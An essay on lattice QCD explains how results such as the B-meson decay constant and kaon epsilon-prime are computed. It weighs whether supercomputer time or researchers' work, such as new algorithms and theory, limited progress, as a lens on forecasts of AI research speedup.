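# People and machine time as limits on progress in lattice QCD, and what this suggests about AI research

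## How a lattice QCD result is made and what each step requires

Quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and related particles. Gluons carry this force between quarks, much as photons carry the electromagnetic force between electric charges. Most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the strong force. The interactions of quarks and gluons supply about 95 percent of the mass of a proton or neutron, and the quarks' own masses only about 5 percent (Clark, Hanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces*).

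At very high energies the strong force is weak enough for physicists to write an answer as a series in its strength and keep the first few terms. Inside a proton the force is so strong that the later terms do not shrink, and the method fails. Berkowitz, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the weak death of the neutron in a femtoscale universe*, give this as the reason for turning to numerical methods. Lattice QCD, which the physicist Kenneth Wilson introduced in 1974, replaces continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid of points a distance *a* apart. Quarks live on the points, and gluons live on the links between neighboring points as small matrices of complex numbers. On a grid of finite size, the theory's sum over every possible arrangement of the fields becomes an ordinary, though enormous, integral. A mathematical change of the time variable then turns the weight of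 each gluon arrangement into something that behaves like a probability, and a computer can draw samples:

⟨O⟩ ≈ (1/N) Σ O[Uᵢ]

Here each Uᵢ is one sampled gluon field, called a configuration, and O is the quantity of interest. The statistical error falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many independent samples.

Because of that rule, lattice QCD has a reputation as a science limited only by computing power. Whether this is true matters outside physics, because forecasts of AI progress depend on a similar question about how much research would speed up with more computers, and how much with more researchers, human or automated. We can start with a single finished result and its inputs.

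### One number, from start to finish

A B⁺ meson consists of an up quark and a bottom antiquark. Occasionally the two annihilate, producing a charged particle, such as a tau, and a neutrino. The rate of this decay is proportional to f²|V|². The decay constant, f, describes how readily the quark and antiquark meet and annihilate. V is a constant in the Standard Model of particle physics, which does not predict its value. Experimenters measure the rate and lattice physicists calculate f, and the two results together determine |V|.

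*B and D meson decay constants from 2+1 flavor improved staggered simulations* (2011) reported a B⁺ decay constant of 196.9 ± 8.9 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy). Bazavov, Bernard and colleagues (2017) reported 189.4 ± 1.4 MeV in *B- and D-meson leptonic decay constants from four-flavor lattice QCD*. The uncertainty fell from 4.5 percent to 0.7 percent.

The later calculation used stored gluon fields generated by the MILC Collaboration, based mainly in the United States, and a formulation of the quarks designed by HPQCD, a British and American collaboration that specializes in high-precision results. A third large group, RBC/UKQCD, includes physicists around Brookhaven National Laboratory and Columbia University and at British universities. It works mostly with a cleaner quark formulation that takes more computer time.

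| Step | Main inputs | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a quark formulation | Theory, judgment | Rival groups can work side by side |
| Generate ensembles | Machine time, programming | Across grid points; poorly across successive samples |
| Solve for propagators | Machine time, programming | Almost fully |
| Contract into correlators | Programming; machine time if there are many quarks | Almost fully |
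| Fit the correlators | Judgment, some programming | The fits can; the choices behind them less so |
| Renormalize | Theory, sometimes machine time | Largely separate from the other steps |
| Extrapolate to zero spacing | Theory, judgment | Waits for data from all the ensembles |

### From a quark formulation to stored gluon fields

The most direct way of putting quarks on a grid produces sixteen particles where there should be one. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedies. Staggered quarks cut the sixteen copies to four and carry a single spin component at each point, so they need less computation. But physicists then have to take a root of the factor that represents quark loops and correct for the leftover copies with a specially adapted theory. Wilson quarks give the unwanted copies a large mass, but this spoils the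 symmetry between left- and right-handed quarks that governs the lightest particles. Domain-wall quarks restore the symmetry by adding a fictitious fifth dimension and placing the left- and right-handed quarks on its opposite faces. With a fifth dimension sixteen layers deep, applying the quark equations once takes about 18 times as many operations per space-time point as with staggered quarks, by the paper's counts.

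Choosing how to represent quarks on the grid takes almost no supercomputer time, but it determines how much computing every later step needs. HPQCD's formulation, "highly improved staggered quarks" (HISQ), has small grid errors even when the grid points are fairly far apart.

Generating ensembles is the first step that takes a large amount of machine time. An ensemble is a stored set of configurations that physicists generate once and reuse for many measurements. The program makes each configuration from the previous one by changing the whole gluon field slightly and then accepting or rejecting the change. Joó, Jung and colleagues (2019) report in *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale* that a single update may need hundreds of solutions of the quark equations. Each update took between ten minutes and an hour on hundreds or thousands of the graphics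 processors (GPUs) in Titan, then a leading American supercomputer. They typically aim for 6,000 to 10,000 updates and end with 400 to 500 usable configurations. At those speeds, 10,000 updates run one after another would take between ten weeks and fourteen months.

Extra processors speed up a chain only up to a point, because as more of them share a grid, each holds a smaller block and spends more of its time exchanging data with its neighbors. Physicists therefore run four or five chains side by side. The first needs about 1,000 updates before its output is usable, and each chain that branches off later needs another 200 to 300 before its samples count as independent.

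Bazavov and colleagues used 24 ensembles at six grid spacings, from about 0.15 down to 0.03 femtometers; a proton is roughly 1.7 femtometers across. Most ensembles held about 1,000 configurations, and the largest grid had 860 million points. On three of the finest ensembles, the topological charge, a global property of the gluon field, changed so slowly that the chains had not sampled it properly. Far longer runs would have fixed this, but the team saved that machine time by correcting the data with a formula from effective theory, which left an uncertainty of about 0.1 percent or less.

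### From propagators to a fitted amplitude

A propagator describes how a quark travels through one configuration from a given starting point. Computing it means solving a very large system of linear equations numerically. Each pair of configuration and starting point is a separate problem, so the work spreads easily over many machines, including cheap ones. According to Joó and colleagues, each solution typically uses 10 to 100 GPUs, and demanding quantities require 100,000 to a million solutions per configuration.

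The computer time needed rises steeply as quarks get lighter. On the grids Bazavov and colleagues used, it grew roughly in inverse proportion to the quark mass in grid units, so halving either the mass or the grid spacing about doubled it. They left out the lightest quarks on their finest ensemble to save computer time, so machine time did limit at least that part of the calculation.

Contraction joins the propagators into a correlator, a function of the time between a particle's creation and its disappearance. This is simple for a meson, which needs only one quark line, one antiquark line and a sum over points. It gets harder with more quarks, because identical quarks can pair up in any order. With n up quarks and m down quarks there are n! × m! pairings, which gives 2 for a proton, 36 for a deuteron and 518,400 for a helium-4 nucleus. Programmers who find ways to reuse intermediate results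 can cut computing time far more than a faster computer would.

The correlator contains the answer mixed with unwanted contributions:

C(t) = Σₙ |zₙ|² exp(−Eₙt)

Each term belongs to one energy state. The lowest energy, E₀, is the particle's mass, and the size of its term gives the decay constant. The terms for heavier, excited versions of the particle shrink as t grows, but the data also become noisier, so the analyst has to decide where to start the fit and how many states to include. For the B and D mesons, Bazavov and colleagues fitted five states from about 0.77 femtometers onward. They repeated the fit with three states and a later start, and counted the difference as an error.

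The final statistical analysis takes almost no computing. Joó and colleagues leave it out of their survey because they say it poses no special computational problem. But in the 2017 error budget for the neutral B meson, the choice of correlator fit contributed 0.39 percent, the same as the combined entry for statistics and the main extrapolation.

### From the grid to the physical value

A grid cannot represent anything smaller than its spacing, so a quantity defined on it can differ by a factor from the same quantity in continuous space. Finding that factor is called renormalization. Theorists either calculate it as a series in the strength of the force or extract it from separate simulations. The 2011 result needed such a factor, but calculations of this quantity with HISQ quarks do not, because a symmetry that survives on the grid fixes the normalization exactly.

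The theoretical idea removed a source of error, but using it in full required a very fine ensemble, which took more machine time. HISQ grid errors grow with the quark's mass, and the bottom quark is heavy. An earlier HPQCD calculation, with spacings down to about 0.045 femtometers, had to extrapolate from lighter quarks to the bottom quark. At 0.03 femtometers, Bazavov and colleagues could simulate the bottom quark directly.

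The last step removes the grid. In simplified form, the team assumed that the decay constant depends on the spacing as

f(a) = f(0) × [1 + c₁α(aΛ)² + c₂(aΛ)⁴ + …]

where α is the strength of the force, Λ is a typical energy scale of about 600 MeV, and the fit determines the coefficients c. The real function also had to describe the dependence on light and heavy quark masses, and it combined three effective theories. It had 60 parameters, which the team fitted to 492 data points at five spacings. They then refitted with between 44 and 61 parameters, with looser assumptions, with the coarsest data added and with the finest removed. The spread among acceptable fits went into the budget as 0.34 percent for the neutral B.

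Physicists in the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group also judge choices like these. Before combining results into averages, they rate how well each calculation controls its systematic errors, including the extrapolation to zero spacing. Their current assessment is Aoki, Blum and colleagues (2024), *FLAG Review 2024*. Some physicists now see room to automate the analysis stages. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) envisions an AI agent, a language model that plans, writes and runs code over many steps, taking a calculation from ensembles through contractions and fits to the extrapolated result.

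### A test for the binding constraint

The binding constraint on a result is the input for which a small increase would have done most to speed up the result or make it more precise. One test is to ask whether doubling the machines or doubling the people would have changed the date or the error more.

Published errors for the neutral B meson allow a rough version of this test. The three largest were 0.39 percent for statistics and the main fit, 0.39 percent for correlator fits and 0.34 percent for the choice of fitting function. Combined with the smaller errors as the square root of the sum of squares, they come to about 0.67 percent. If the team had doubled its samples at the same lattice spacings, the total would have fallen to about 0.62 percent if only the first error shrank by √2, and to about 0.50 percent if all three did. A theorist who found the perfect fitting function would have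 removed the third error and brought the total to about 0.58 percent. These figures are rough, and doubled machine time could have produced a finer ensemble instead, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor either machine time or theorists' work.

The axial coupling of the neutron determines how fast a free neutron decays. Berkowitz and colleagues recall that lattice researchers had forecast 2 percent precision for it by about 2020, using the next generation of supercomputers. Berkowitz's group reached 1 percent by 2018 on existing machines, using a new kind of propagator that let them extract the signal at early lattice times, before noise overwhelms it. A conventional calculation with ten times as many samples was less precise. Going from 2 percent to 1 by sampling alone would have taken four times as many samples, so doubling the machines could not have matched the new method.

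Once the method existed, progress again depended more on computing time. The coupling has to be known to about 0.2 percent to help settle a disagreement between two ways of measuring the neutron's lifetime. By the 1/√N rule, reducing the error from 1 percent to 0.2 percent takes 25 times as many samples. The team expected more computing time to reduce all three of its largest errors.

A field can be short of both people and machine time, since being short of something means only that more of it would help. The two also depend on each other in lattice QCD. A new supercomputer is of little use until someone has rewritten the programs to run efficiently on its processors, and a new method produces no results without machine time. If the two are needed in fixed proportions, doubling only one achieves nothing. Boyle and colleagues ask for both computers at least ten times as capable as the first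 exascale machines (which do a billion billion operations a second) and secure careers for the people who write the software.

The answer to the test also depends on the time period considered. Porting code to a new architecture has an estimated lead time of several years, so programmers hired today may not reduce this year's error bars at all but may greatly reduce those five years from now.

### What happens when one step gets faster

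The constraint can also move from one step to another within a single calculation. If a fraction p of the original running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which applies to a fixed amount of work whose parts are done one after another. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. For example, if the accelerated part originally took 80 percent of the time, the whole can run at most five times faster.

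In *Accelerating QDP++/Chroma on GPUs* (2011), Winter moved a lattice program's propagator solver to a GPU, which made the solver about 30 times faster but the full set of measurements only about twice as fast. Putting s = 30 and S = 2 into the formula gives p ≈ 0.52, so the solver had taken only about half of the original time. (Winter had chosen a rather heavy quark, for which solving is fast.) The routines still on the CPU, which smear the quark fields and assemble the correlators, then took roughly 97 percent of the remaining time. When Winter moved those to the GPU as well, the full set of measurements ran more than ten times as fast as it had originally. Joó and colleagues describe the same shift across the field, where preparing quark sources took negligible time until GPUs and better algorithms sped up the solvers, and then became a bottleneck.

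## The case that machine time was the limit

Lattice physicists of the 1990s usually said they were short of computers. Edwards (2025), in *USQCD*, a talk on the history of the American lattice collaboration, sums up the position around 1990 as "Not enough computing resources!" This is a recollection from 35 years later, but documents from the time support it. *Studying quarks and gluons on mimd parallel computers* (1991) describes lattice QCD simulations as "limited by the availability of computer power". In *Teraflops For Europe* (Europhysics News, 1991), H. Satz of the CERN laboratory in Geneva wrote that the field was still "orders of magnitude removed" from the computing it needed, and that only a large jump in power would bring the next level of understanding.

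Edwards traces the QCD Teraflop Project to a restaurant meeting during the 1990 lattice conference in Tallahassee, Florida. That October, 16 North American universities and laboratories, together with the computer maker Thinking Machines, submitted a proposal to the US Department of Energy for a machine that would sustain one teraflop (a trillion arithmetic operations per second) on QCD. They asked for $39 million to buy a stripped-down version within three years.

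At a conference in November 1992, Gottlieb estimated what a teraflops machine could do (*The QCD Teraflops Project*). In the approximation that leaves out quark loops, which needs less computing, it would produce 100 independent configurations in 15 days on a grid with 81 times as many points as the best grid then in use. With quark loops, a run with fairly light quarks on a 32³ × 64 grid would take about 800 hours for staggered quarks and 4,000 hours for Wilson quarks.

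The project went through three designs and got "no bites", in Edwards's words. By the end of 1994, according to *The status of US Teraflops-scale projects* (1994), its physicists had joined a broader project across several sciences, while a smaller group centered at Columbia was building its own 0.8-teraflop computer. The Columbia design became QCDSP, which reached a combined peak of about one teraflop at Columbia and Brookhaven in 1998. Its sustained speed was only about 0.3 teraflops, according to *Computational Infrastructure for Lattice Gauge Theory* (Brower, Christ and colleagues, 2002). Gottlieb had hoped for a full teraflop by the spring of 1995.

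American lattice physicists founded USQCD in 2000 to make their case together. Edwards says they did so because Japan's Earth Simulator supercomputer had alarmed Americans and the Department of Energy was starting a program for scientific computing. The new collaboration drafted a response to the program at its first meeting.

### What physicists expected from more machines

The best evidence that computing was the limit is a set of forecasts that Brower and colleagues, the leaders of the new collaboration, made in 2002. Experimenters had measured, to within 4 percent, how fast neutral B mesons turn into their antiparticles. To extract a constant of the Standard Model from this, physicists also needed a lattice result, and its error was 35 percent. Brower and colleagues estimated that a year of computing at a sustained 0.5 teraflops would cut the lattice error to 18 percent, and a year at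 10 teraflops to 9 percent. For the corresponding kaon process, the experimental error was 2 percent and the lattice error was 20 percent, which they estimated the same amounts of computing would cut to 10 and 5 percent. On this account, a shortage of machine time limited what physicists could learn from expensive measurements.

The forecast error also falls slowly as computing increases. Going from 0.5 to 10 teraflop-years, a factor of 20, only halves it. If all the error had been statistical, 20 times as many samples would have cut it by a factor of about 4.5. Much of the extra computing presumably had to go into lighter quarks and finer grids, where each sample takes more computation.

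Simulating quarks at their physical masses seemed to require a prohibitive amount of computing time. Two Japanese collaborations, CP-PACS and JLQCD, had measured how the computing time for Wilson quarks rose as the quarks got lighter. *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD* (2009) applies their formula to a typical ensemble of 1,000 configurations in a box 3 femtometers across, with a spacing of 0.1 femtometers. The ensemble would take 25 teraflop-years with quarks heavy enough to give a pion of 300 MeV, about twice its real mass, and more than 600 at the real pion mass. Lattice physicists called this the "cost wall", or the "Berlin Wall" after the city where they discussed it at their 2001 conference. Brower and colleagues hoped to have just over 20 teraflops running by the end of 2006, so a single ensemble at the real mass would have occupied their whole facility for about 30 years.

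The shortage of machine time also influenced which formulation of quarks physicists used. Because Wilson quarks took so much computing time to simulate, many thought that staggered quarks, whose theoretical basis was in dispute, were the only feasible choice for light-quark simulations on teraflop machines.

The argument was still current two decades later. In May 2021 reviewers for the Department of Energy asked USQCD to give priority to a strong-force contribution to the muon's magnetism, and to seek a decisive prediction before the next results from the Fermilab experiment. According to *Report from the Executive Committee* (Edwards 2023), USQCD agreed with the spirit of the request but replied that the pace of predictions was "impossible without sufficient resources", meaning time on the largest national supercomputers, such as Frontier and Aurora.

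Most of these statements come from people who were applying for computers, so they had an incentive to stress their need. Some of that need was also relative to other countries. Brower and colleagues warned that theorists in Europe and Japan already had more computing than Americans. A bigger American machine would have changed who got a result first as well as when the world got it.

### A survey in which most respondents asked for people

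A 2003 survey allows a comparison of lattice physicists with theorists in neighboring fields. The Nuclear Science Advisory Committee (NSAC), which advises the US government, sent a questionnaire to federally funded nuclear theorists, and 79 replied, about 40 percent of those eligible. NSAC's report, *A Vision for Nuclear Theory* (2003), gives the tallies.

One question was whether theorists were dealing adequately with the key problems of their subfield and, if not, what was missing. Of the 62 who answered, 8, most of whom worked on lattice QCD, wanted more computing power. Another 12 saw no great need for large computing initiatives; one wrote that "creative thought, and not brute force, is the path to progress". Thirteen explicitly supported new theoretical techniques, and a majority of all respondents asked for more personnel. When NSAC asked where a modest increase in funding would do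 most good, 30 of 57 respondents named students and postdocs, 23 named new positions, and 4, all lattice theorists, named computers.

This is weak evidence against the view that lattice QCD was compute-bound. Of the 73 respondents who described their computing, 44 did no large-scale work, so their opinions of supercomputers are a poor guide to a field that depends on them. The lattice theorists' replies fit the view that their field was unusually short of machines, but only a handful named computers, and the tallies do not show how many asked for people instead. One comment in favor of computers called computing infrastructure crucial to an effort with "international impact", so it concerned an American group's standing among its rivals as much as the progress of the science.

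### The 2004 dispute over who had made the progress

DeTar and Gottlieb, of the MILC Collaboration, surveyed the field in *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics Comes of Age*, published in *Physics Today* in February 2004. They credited algorithmic and theoretical improvements with bringing the accuracy of results to 1 or 2 percent over the previous four years. They called improved actions (better ways of writing the theory on a grid) the most important recent theoretical advance.

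Herbert Neuberger, a theorist at Rutgers University, objected within days. In *Lattice Field Theory* (Neuberger 2004), he wrote that computer technology had held back simulations with quarks, and that most American computer time had gone to a few large collaborations, of which MILC was the oldest. He also wrote that "[p]rogress was made at essentially the rate that computer power got cheaper." This supports the compute-bound view, and it comes from a critic of the large collaborations. But Neuberger offered no measurements for the claim, and the sentence does not appear in the letter that *Physics Today* printed in September, so it is best read as a passing judgment in a polemic.

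Two of the steps Neuberger considered most important were the discovery that leaving out quark loops gives surprisingly accurate results and the algorithm that made it possible to put the loops back in. Neuberger wrote that neither had originated with MILC. In the printed letter, *More on Numerical Lattice QCD* (2004), Neuberger argued that concentrating computing power in a few large collaborations had tended to stifle individual thinking and risk-taking, and that more money should go to small groups, or even single researchers, to buy clusters of ordinary computers. If this is right, the way funders shared out machine time reduced the supply of ideas.

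DeTar and Gottlieb replied in *More on Numerical Lattice QCD* (2004) that MILC's allocation was a set of modest grants to its members, who could make such progress only by pooling them. About 40 physicists outside MILC were using its stored gluon fields, and three other collaborations had contributed to the results. They wrote that the "vastly more computationally expensive" formulations with exact left-right symmetry that Neuberger preferred had not yet produced anything comparable. They also called the work on improved algorithms "unquestionably a nontrivial advance".

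The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Neuberger accepted that computing cost was holding back the exact formulation and expected a few more years of cheaper computers to solve that problem. DeTar and Gottlieb, whose collaboration was among the heaviest users of machine time, credited new methods for much of the recent gain. They disagreed about whose ideas had mattered and whether staggered quarks were sound. Neuberger had predicted that physicists could forget all work with staggered quarks once they could simulate the exact kind, but the B-meson result of 2017 used staggered quarks.

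### Faster algorithms as a product of labor

While this argument was going on, other physicists were finding a way through the cost wall. Each update of the gluon field consists of many small steps, and at each step the program has to solve the quark equations to find the force that the quarks exert on the field. The new method begins by splitting the quarks' contribution into two factors:

det(D†D) = det(D†D + μ²) × det[D†D / (D†D + μ²)]

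Here D is the matrix of the quark equations and μ is an extra mass that the programmer chooses. The factor with μ² added behaves like a heavier quark, so its equations are quick to solve, and it supplies most of the force. The remaining factor contains the effect of the light quark. Its equations are slow to solve, but its force is small. Since the error of a step depends on the force multiplied by the step's length, the program can take long steps with the small force and short steps with the large one, so it solves the slow equations far less often.

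*HMC algorithm with multiple time scale integration and mass preconditioning* tested a version of this method and moved the wall to lighter quarks. A related method, which divides the grid into blocks, performed about as well. *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD* puts the saving from the new algorithms at a factor of 20 to 30. By 2008 the wall had nearly gone. Earlier, simulating a quark mass of about 20 MeV would have needed an unrealistic amount of computing. *Lattice QCD* (2008) reports that with the new algorithms, the computing needed stayed almost flat down to about 5 MeV, and supercomputers of the day could run practical simulations.

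These figures allow a rough calculation of what machines and algorithms each contributed. The table gives the years needed to generate 1,000 configurations at the real pion mass, assuming a 20- to 30-fold saving applies there too.

| | Sustaining 1 teraflop (the 1990 request) | Sustaining 20 teraflops (the 2002 plan for 2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm | More than 600 years | More than 30 years |
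| Newer algorithms | 20 to 30 years | 1 to 1.5 years |

Neither change would have been enough alone. The machine improvement gave a factor of 20 and the algorithmic improvement slightly more. These gains multiply because a better algorithm reduces the number of operations and a better machine does each one faster. A physicist who had looked only at the machines would have attributed all of the progress to computing.

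Algorithmic gains count as a contribution of labor because people produce them. Someone has to find which steps use the most operations, think of a way to avoid them, prove that the new procedure still samples the right distribution, and test it. Supporters of the compute-bound view can point out that physicists only worked on algorithms because computing was scarce. But this means that people could make up for a shortage of computers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only computers mattered.

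Over the long run, better algorithms seem to have contributed a great deal. Boyle and colleagues judge that over almost 40 years the yearly gain from algorithms was "broadly similar to, and additional to" the gain from Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips. Kronfeld, Tschirhart and colleagues (2013), in *Project X*, rated new algorithms at least as important to the field as better hardware. Both judgments are rough, and they are not independent, since Andreas Kronfeld is an author of both documents. *Project X* also reported that USQCD's computing resources had been doubling about every 1.5 years. At that pace machines improve about a hundredfold in a decade, and an equal gain from algorithms would make the total about ten-thousandfold. The factor of 20 to 30 that broke the cost wall was worth about seven years of hardware growth at the same pace.

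Kronfeld and colleagues add that algorithmic progress is less smooth and harder to predict than hardware progress. This helps to explain why the funding requests focus on machines, since a committee can forecast what a computer will do in four years but not when someone will invent a better algorithm. Brower and colleagues based their 2002 error forecasts on the measured performance of existing algorithms, a cautious approach that leaves out the contribution of new ideas. The same unpredictability limits the argument that a shortage of people held the field back. Nothing in this record shows that twice as many theorists in 2001 would have found the faster algorithms sooner.

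Physicists also produced some of the field's machine time themselves, by building computers. In the early 1980s several groups of theorists, including teams in Rome, Edinburgh, Tsukuba and New York, began to build parallel computers because commercial ones did not exploit the regular structure of the lattice. Christ (2024), in *The co-evolution of HPC computing and LQCD*, describes a 16-processor machine that Columbia finished in 1985 for $150,000. It updated the gluon field slightly faster than a Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the period. *Computers for Lattice Field Theories* found that parallel computers, many of them built for lattice QCD, were gaining speed at roughly twice the rate of conventional vector supercomputers and had overtaken them around 1991. Later Columbia designs led to IBM's Blue Gene series. Christ warns that hardware projects take longer than anyone imagines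 and depend on highly talented collaborators.

### Whether the algorithms needed large machines

If better algorithms could only come from work on large computers, then machine time was still the limit, though indirectly. Ukawa (2015), in *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD*, describes a cycle in which large simulations improved physicists' understanding of lattice QCD, this understanding led to better algorithms, and the algorithms made better use of the next generation of machines. Early numerical work had a similar effect. According to *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022), physicists learned from the limits of their first calculations that computing power alone would not be enough, and intense research on methods began in the 1980s.

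In 1992 Gottlieb estimated that a teraflop machine would need less than half a year for a run with Wilson quarks light enough to give a pion of roughly 190 MeV. CP-PACS and JLQCD later derived a formula from their own simulations, which implies that a machine sustaining one teraflop would have needed 25 years for a pion of 300 MeV on a grid of similar size. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Gottlieb did not state the number of configurations. But the gap is so wide that physicists probably did not know how steeply machine time rises as quarks get lighter until they had done large runs.

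Finding the remedy took much less computing. *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions* compares the old and new methods by the computing needed to generate an ensemble on a grid of 24³ × 40 points, or about 550,000. The largest grid in the 2017 B-meson calculation had about 1,500 times as many. A group with a modest computer could try out an idea on the smaller grid, which supports Neuberger's case for giving clusters to small teams. Brower and colleagues wanted much larger machines as well, but they too thought clusters were particularly suitable for developing new algorithms.

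It seems most likely, then, that large machines were needed to reveal the problem and use the solution, but mattered less for inventing it. Difficulties that appear only at scale, such as the slowing of the topological charge on very fine grids, are an exception. Boyle and colleagues report on an algorithm that moves the long-wavelength parts of the gluon field faster than the rest, and early tests suggest that it could greatly reduce the slowdown. Those tests used small physical volumes, and testing whether the gain holds in large ones will take a lot of machine time.

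## Calculations that waited for a method

The faster algorithms of the 2000s shortened calculations that physicists already knew how to set up. Theorists had wanted to calculate the decay of a kaon into two pions since the early 1980s, but they lacked a reliable method, and the approximations they used turned out to fail. A larger computer would have reduced the statistical error but not the error from those approximations.

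Kaons are mesons that contain a strange quark or antiquark. Their decays violate CP symmetry, the rule that nature would behave the same way if every particle were swapped for its antiparticle and the world were reflected in a mirror. Physicists need CP violation to explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and the amount in the Standard Model seems too small. Most of the violation in kaons, measured by a number called ε, comes from the way a kaon mixes with its antiparticle. A far smaller part, ε′, arises in the decay itself. It amounts to a few parts per million, so even a small contribution from unknown particles could change it noticeably.

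Experimenters at CERN and Fermilab measured the ratio ε′/ε as (16.6 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁴. Amarjit Soni, a theorist at Brookhaven, had worked on the corresponding theoretical calculation since about 1982. In a 2015 talk at CERN, *The quest for the direct CP violation parameter, ε′/ε*, he estimated that the measurement had taken more than 20 years and very likely well over $200 million. He said it had had no impact on theory because nobody could calculate the Standard Model's prediction reliably enough to compare.

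The prediction depends on two complex numbers:

ε′/ε ∝ (Re A₂ / Re A₀) × [Im A₂ / Re A₂ − Im A₀ / Re A₀]

A₀ and A₂ are the amplitudes for decay into the two possible combinations of pions, which differ in isospin, a quantity based on the fact that up and down quarks are nearly interchangeable. Measured decay rates give the real parts of the amplitudes, but the imaginary parts, which carry the CP violation, have to be calculated. The RBC group, the American half of RBC/UKQCD, made this calculation its flagship project around 1997.

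### The missing symmetry

The weak force acts at energies around 80 GeV (billion electronvolts), far beyond what a grid can resolve. Theorists therefore replace it with ten "operators", each describing one way for four quarks to meet at a point and turn a strange quark into a down quark. The lattice calculation must find how strongly each operator connects a kaon to a pair of pions. On a grid, simpler operators contaminate these ten, and the contamination grows as the grid spacing shrinks. Chiral symmetry, the symmetry between left- and right-handed quarks, prevents most of it.

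Soni and Claude Bernard began with Wilson quarks, which break chiral symmetry, so they had to cancel large unwanted terms to find a small remainder. More computing would not have solved this, since a finer grid makes the cancellation harder. Around 1995 Soni and Tom Blum turned to domain-wall quarks, which nearly restore the symmetry. One unwanted term still remains, and it grows as 1/a² as the grid spacing a shrinks. Bai, Blum and colleagues (2015) warned in *Standard Model Prediction for Direct CP Violation in K→ππ Decay* that this term can be 20 times larger than the physical terms when the kaon and the pions have unequal energies. They measured the term and subtracted it at every time step.

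Domain-wall quarks may not have been the only way. Soni's talk mentions a 2015 calculation by Ishizuka and colleagues that used Wilson quarks and another symmetry, which combines CP with an exchange of strange and down quarks. It covered only the simpler case of pions at rest. This approach also depended on a theoretical idea, which Soni and three colleagues had proposed in 1987, almost thirty years before the calculation.

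Soni's list of the stages, with the machines used at each, runs as follows.

| Date | Approach | Machine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1982 | Wilson quarks, no quark loops | Cray supercomputers | No chiral symmetry |
| About 1997 | Domain-wall quarks, no quark loops | QCDSP, about 1 teraflop | Leaving out quark loops distorts the most important operator |
| About 2002 | Domain-wall quarks with quark loops | QCDSP, about 1 teraflop | The strange quark is too heavy for the effective theory |
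| About 2006 | Two pions simulated directly, at rest | QCDOC, about 10 teraflops | The pions have the wrong energy |
| About 2011 | Two pions with the right energy | Blue Gene/Q, about 100 teraflops | Noise and systematic errors |
| 2015 | The same | Seeking about 1,500 teraflops | The same |

In the first three stages, physicists calculated simpler processes instead of simulating two pions, and used an effective theory of light mesons to infer the decay they wanted. The 2002 calculation showed that the corrections to this theory were large, because the strange quark is too heavy for it to work well. With a faster machine, physicists could have calculated the simpler processes more precisely, but the inference would have been just as unreliable. Computing helped more with the missing quark loops, since including them mainly took machine time and algorithms. But it was two theorists, Maarten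 Golterman and Elisabetta Pallante, who showed how badly leaving the loops out affected this decay.

### Two pions in a box

Simulating the two pions directly had its own problem. Lattice simulations run in imaginary time, so the lowest-energy state dominates a correlator at late times. In an ordinary box, that state is two pions at rest, with a combined energy of about 260 MeV. A real kaon has a mass of nearly 500 MeV, and its pions carry all of that energy. Kelly, in *Review of Lattice QCD calculations of kaon decays*, points out that the late-time signal therefore comes from an unphysical decay that does not conserve energy. Imaginary time also hides how the pions scatter off each other as they separate. For these reasons, a theorem by Luciano Maiani and Massimo Testa seemed to rule out direct simulation.

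Laurent Lellouch and Martin Lüscher found a way around it, published in 2001, that makes use of the box. Two pions in a box of side L can have only certain momenta k, and the force between them shifts the allowed values:

δ(k) + φ(kL/2π) = nπ

Here n is a whole number, φ is a known function that depends only on the shape of the box, and δ is the scattering phase shift, which describes how far the force between the pions displaces their waves. Physicists can measure the pions' energy in the simulation, work out k from it, and read off δ. Lellouch and Lüscher then showed how to convert the amplitude M that a simulation finds in the box into the amplitude A in open space:

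|A|² ∝ (m_K/k)³ × [q φ′(q) + k δ′(k)] × |M|², with q = kL/2π

where m_K is the kaon's mass and the primes denote derivatives. The bracket corrects for the way the box crowds the pions together.

This relation would still have been needed in a bigger box. The allowed energies are closer together there, so more states lie below the one with the right energy, and pions at rest still dominate the late-time signal.

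The relation applies to a two-pion state with the kaon's energy. In an ordinary box that is an excited state, and its signal is hard to separate from the noise. The solution was to change the boundary conditions, which determine what happens when a particle leaves one side of the box and re-enters at the opposite side. Normally its wave continues unchanged. If the wave changes sign instead, at least half a wavelength has to fit into the box, so a pion cannot be at rest and its momentum in that direction is at least π/L, where L is the length of the box.

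Bai and colleagues used a box 4.6 femtometers across, for which π/L is about 135 MeV. With the sign change in all three directions, each pion has a momentum of about 234 MeV and an energy of about 275 MeV, so two free pions would have a total energy of about 549 MeV. The attraction between them lowers this to 498 ± 11 MeV, which matches the simulated kaon's mass of 490.6 ± 2.4 MeV. The collaboration chose the box size to get this match.

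For A₂, the collaboration only had to apply the sign change to the down quark. For A₀, this would have treated charged and neutral pions differently and mixed the two isospin combinations, so the collaboration used "G-parity" boundary conditions, which turn an up quark into a down antiquark as it crosses the edge. This doubled the computation and required substantial changes to the code and new contractions. It also made existing ensembles unusable, because the gluon fields must satisfy the new boundary conditions too. Later work suggests that another method could have replaced this one.

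### The first amplitude

Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2012), in *The K→(ππ)I=2 Decay Amplitude from Lattice QCD*, reported the easier amplitude, A₂, from 63 configurations. Its real part was (1.436 ± 0.063 ± 0.258) × 10⁻⁸ GeV, where the first error is statistical and the second systematic. Experiment gives 1.479 ± 0.004 in the same units. They also determined the imaginary part for the first time. The systematic error was 18 percent, mostly because they had used one coarse grid. By 2015 the collaboration had repeated the calculation at two finer spacings and reduced the total errors to 10 to 12 percent, a step limited by machine time.

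According to the 2012 paper, a realistic calculation took several decades because it needed the theory of two pions in a finite box and the boundary conditions, but also better algorithms and access to teraflops-scale computers, which had only recently made simulations at the real quark masses possible.

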